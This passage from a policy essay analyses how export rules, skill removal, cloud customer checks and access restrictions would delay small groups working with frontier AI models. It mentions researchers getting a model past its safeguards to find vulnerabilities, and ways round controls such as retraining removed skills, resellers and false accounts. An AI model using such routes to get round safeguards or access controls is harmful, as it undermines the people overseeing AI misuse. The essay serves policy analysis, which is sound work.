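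On October 16, China proposed going further, with export controls on 23 AI technologies. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that they would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but the draft exempts technology that is already public. Future open releases would get automatic licences, which *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) describes as amounting to approval almost as soon as a company reports the export. The draft does not cover access through APIs, apps or websites.

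As written, these rules would have little effect on small groups. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 1 TB, more than an eight-chip server with 640 GB of memory can hold. Most groups that run their own models already use models well below the size threshold, and the other groups can use an API.

The draft gives Beijing a way to stop future releases. Companies must already register certain technology exports in advance, stating the recipient, destination and intended use, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Registration has been quick so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for open release by October 22, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4. But officials could later make the licences harder to get. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports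 amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

Ending open-weight releases would be a serious loss for outside groups. It would affect those that want a cheap coding agent, as well as anyone who needs the weights to study a model's internal workings or to distil from a teacher model's probabilities. Copies already downloaded would keep working, so the effect would grow slowly as those models went out of date.

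### Whether a developer can leave a skill out

A less drastic option is to remove a dangerous skill from a model before releasing its weights. When Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, the model failed twice as many hacking tasks as before but still completed 81% of them, down from 90.5%.

The skill survived because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what it does with unusual inputs, and write and debug a test. It can learn all of that without examples of attacks. A group that has the weights can also train some of the missing knowledge back in, or paste a description of a technique into the prompt.

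AI research is probably even harder to separate from ordinary coding than hacking is. Hacking tools have an unusual purpose, and developers can filter out much of the text about attacks without most programmers noticing. Training code looks much the same whether it is for an AI lab or a hospital that predicts admissions. Filtering it all out would make the model worse for many paying customers, and an agent could still read the relevant papers and documentation while it worked. Developers also have little desire to remove the skill. Moonshot, for example, advertises K3's scores on tests of AI research.

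Suppose a developer did it anyway, and success on machine-learning coding tasks fell by as much as K3.1 Pro's hacking score did. If the agent notices its failures and tries again, the average number of attempts per task rises from 1/0.905 = 1.10 to 1/0.81 = 1.23. The two weeks of coding in the invented 30-week project would grow to about 2.2 weeks. Unnoticed failures would do more harm, but a filter of this strength probably wouldn't stop a group.

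### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could ask who is renting their chips and why. This would affect experiments, training and running open-weight models on rented servers, but not coding or data generation through an API.

It is hard to choose how large a chip rental should be before it triggers a check on the customer. A threshold of 1,000 chips would help find a hidden frontier project but miss a team renting 64, while a threshold of eight would cover that team along with a great many ordinary businesses and students. Some of the most useful work needs even less compute. Training *s1* took about 7 GPU-hours, and each of the two speedrun contestants METR interviewed spent no more than about $4,000 on GPUs. Nobody could usefully question every customer with a bill that small. Groups can also avoid the checks by using a university cluster, buying a gaming GPU, or splitting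 their experiments between providers.

Checks would work better on large training runs, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, which makes a run hard to split across several cloud companies. But few small groups do such runs. For them, it probably matters more that cloud companies also sell other companies' models, since a model provider's own controls don't help if a reseller can get around them through a cloud platform.

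### The most that a control on hosted models can delay a group

If a control takes a hosted model away from a group, and an open-weight model that does the group's work equally well becomes available L months later, the control can delay the group by at most L months. Even if the group did nothing in the meantime, it could then follow its original plan with the open model, and every result would arrive L months late.

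The group would normally keep working in the meantime. If it works at speed u with the model it lost and at speed v with the best alternative, it falls behind by (u − v)L units of work. At its old speed it would have done that work in

delay = (1 − v/u) × L

For everyday coding, L is roughly three to five months at the moment. Some examples:

| Work | What the group uses while it waits | Upper bound | Estimated delay |
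|---|---|---|---|
| The invented 30-week project | An open model that makes coding 3 times as fast instead of 5 | 3–5 months | 5–9 days |
| The same project | No agent | 3–5 months | 23–38 days |
| Automated optimiser experiments | Kimi K3 instead of Fable 5 | 3–5 months | 37–63 days |

The last row uses the training steps each model cut in a day as a crude measure of its speed. For very hard or unfamiliar problems, the upper bound is more than seven months.

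In some cases, access controls cause no delay. The US government imposed the June controls after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, so the controls did not delay access to that ability. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but anyone can check the result for K2.7. Officials may also have feared that the same method would get Fable 5 to do something more harmful.

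If the control applies to every new hosted model, the group stays up to L behind permanently, but the delay doesn't accumulate from year to year. This bound holds only if the group can run the open model or find a company that hosts it. The controls themselves may also lengthen L, because some open-weight developers use closed models to write training tasks and grade answers. If defences against distillation doubled L from four months to eight, the maximum delay that other controls could impose on a small group would also double. If developers stopped releasing strong open models, there would be no bound.

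This is why restricting hosted models can't slow small groups much as long as governments allow strong open-weight releases. The restrictions may still be worthwhile if defenders use the few months of delay to fix the weaknesses that a new model finds.

### The case for equal access

A three-month delay in access matters more to an auditor, because testing a model may be of little use once the lab has been running it for that long. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers and auditors should get models as good as those lab employees use. Donors could then spend billions of dollars on AI labour for safety work. The essay also warns that precedents set now may be hard to reverse.

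A commenter adds that most good safety work will probably happen outside the leading company when it matters most. Even safety staff at the other labs will be outsiders, and the leader may let only a few of its own employees use its best model.

Giving outsiders access adds risk, because each person with access can misuse the model or lose their password to a spy. The same commenter thinks labs could keep the added risk small if there were, say, one outsider for every five employees. That seems right if the outsiders are as careful as staff and as easy to monitor, which a researcher working alone at home may not be. But labs will also need to protect their models against their own employees, and the same protections would make outside access safer. The number of outsiders could also be small, since according to the essay three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit.

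Many of the people making this case work for groups that would gain from it, though their work also means they know what the limits do. Someone from the evaluator Apollo reported in the comments that Apollo had no access to a version of Fable 5 without its AI research classifiers. Other commenters disagreed over whether evaluators should reveal any special access they have. Keeping this access secret makes evaluators less of a target for hackers and spares the lab requests from everyone else, but makes it harder for outsiders to see whom a lab has refused.

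Vetted access is a reasonable compromise, particularly if labs tailor it to the work. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* recommends a "research API" that gives outsiders the least access their research requires. Interviews with AI researchers showed that lack of access often limits their work, and that their needs vary greatly by field. An auditor may need a model without safeguards for two weeks. Someone who studies how models learn needs to fine-tune one, but can probably leave the hacking safeguards on. A group that just wants a faster coding agent needs only an exemption from the AI research classifier.

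Vetting favours people the labs already know. An established evaluator such as METR has at least sometimes got an unrestricted model to test, while a second-year PhD student with a good idea and no publications may not get a reply. This would let the labs choose who scrutinises them, even in a programme meant to protect outside scrutiny. Labs could reduce this problem by letting universities vouch for their researchers and by publishing how many applicants they turn down.

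### The controls compared

The table describes the effects on a small group that the control excludes or restricts.

| Control | Coding | Experiments | Data generation | Who else it hits | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract ban on competing models | Hardly cut | Hardly cut | Slightly cut | Start-ups and academics who obey the terms | Labs rarely notice small users |
| Identity and location checks | Cut | Cut | Cut | Foreign students and staff | Resellers, false accounts, bought conversations |
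| Vetted access | Slightly cut | Partly cut | Partly cut | Evaluators and academics not on the list | Public models that soon catch up |
| High prices and rate limits | Hardly cut | Slightly cut | Heavily cut | Students, groups in poorer countries | Cheaper rival models |
| Hidden reasoning, detection of bulk copying | Not cut | Not cut | Partly cut | Developers whose requests set off false alarms | Open-weight teachers, small orders |
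| Delayed or withheld release | Slightly cut | Partly cut | Partly cut | Everyone outside the lab, including defenders | Older and rival models |
| Limits on releasing or exporting weights | Slightly cut while hosted access lasts | Slightly cut while hosted access lasts | Partly cut | Researchers who study models' internals | Copies already downloaded, smaller models |
| Leaving AI research skill out of open weights | Slightly cut | Slightly cut | Hardly cut | Anyone who writes data-analysis code | Retraining, documents in the prompt |
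| Customer checks by cloud companies | Not cut | Large runs only | Not cut | Ordinary businesses that rent chips | University clusters, own GPUs, small runs |
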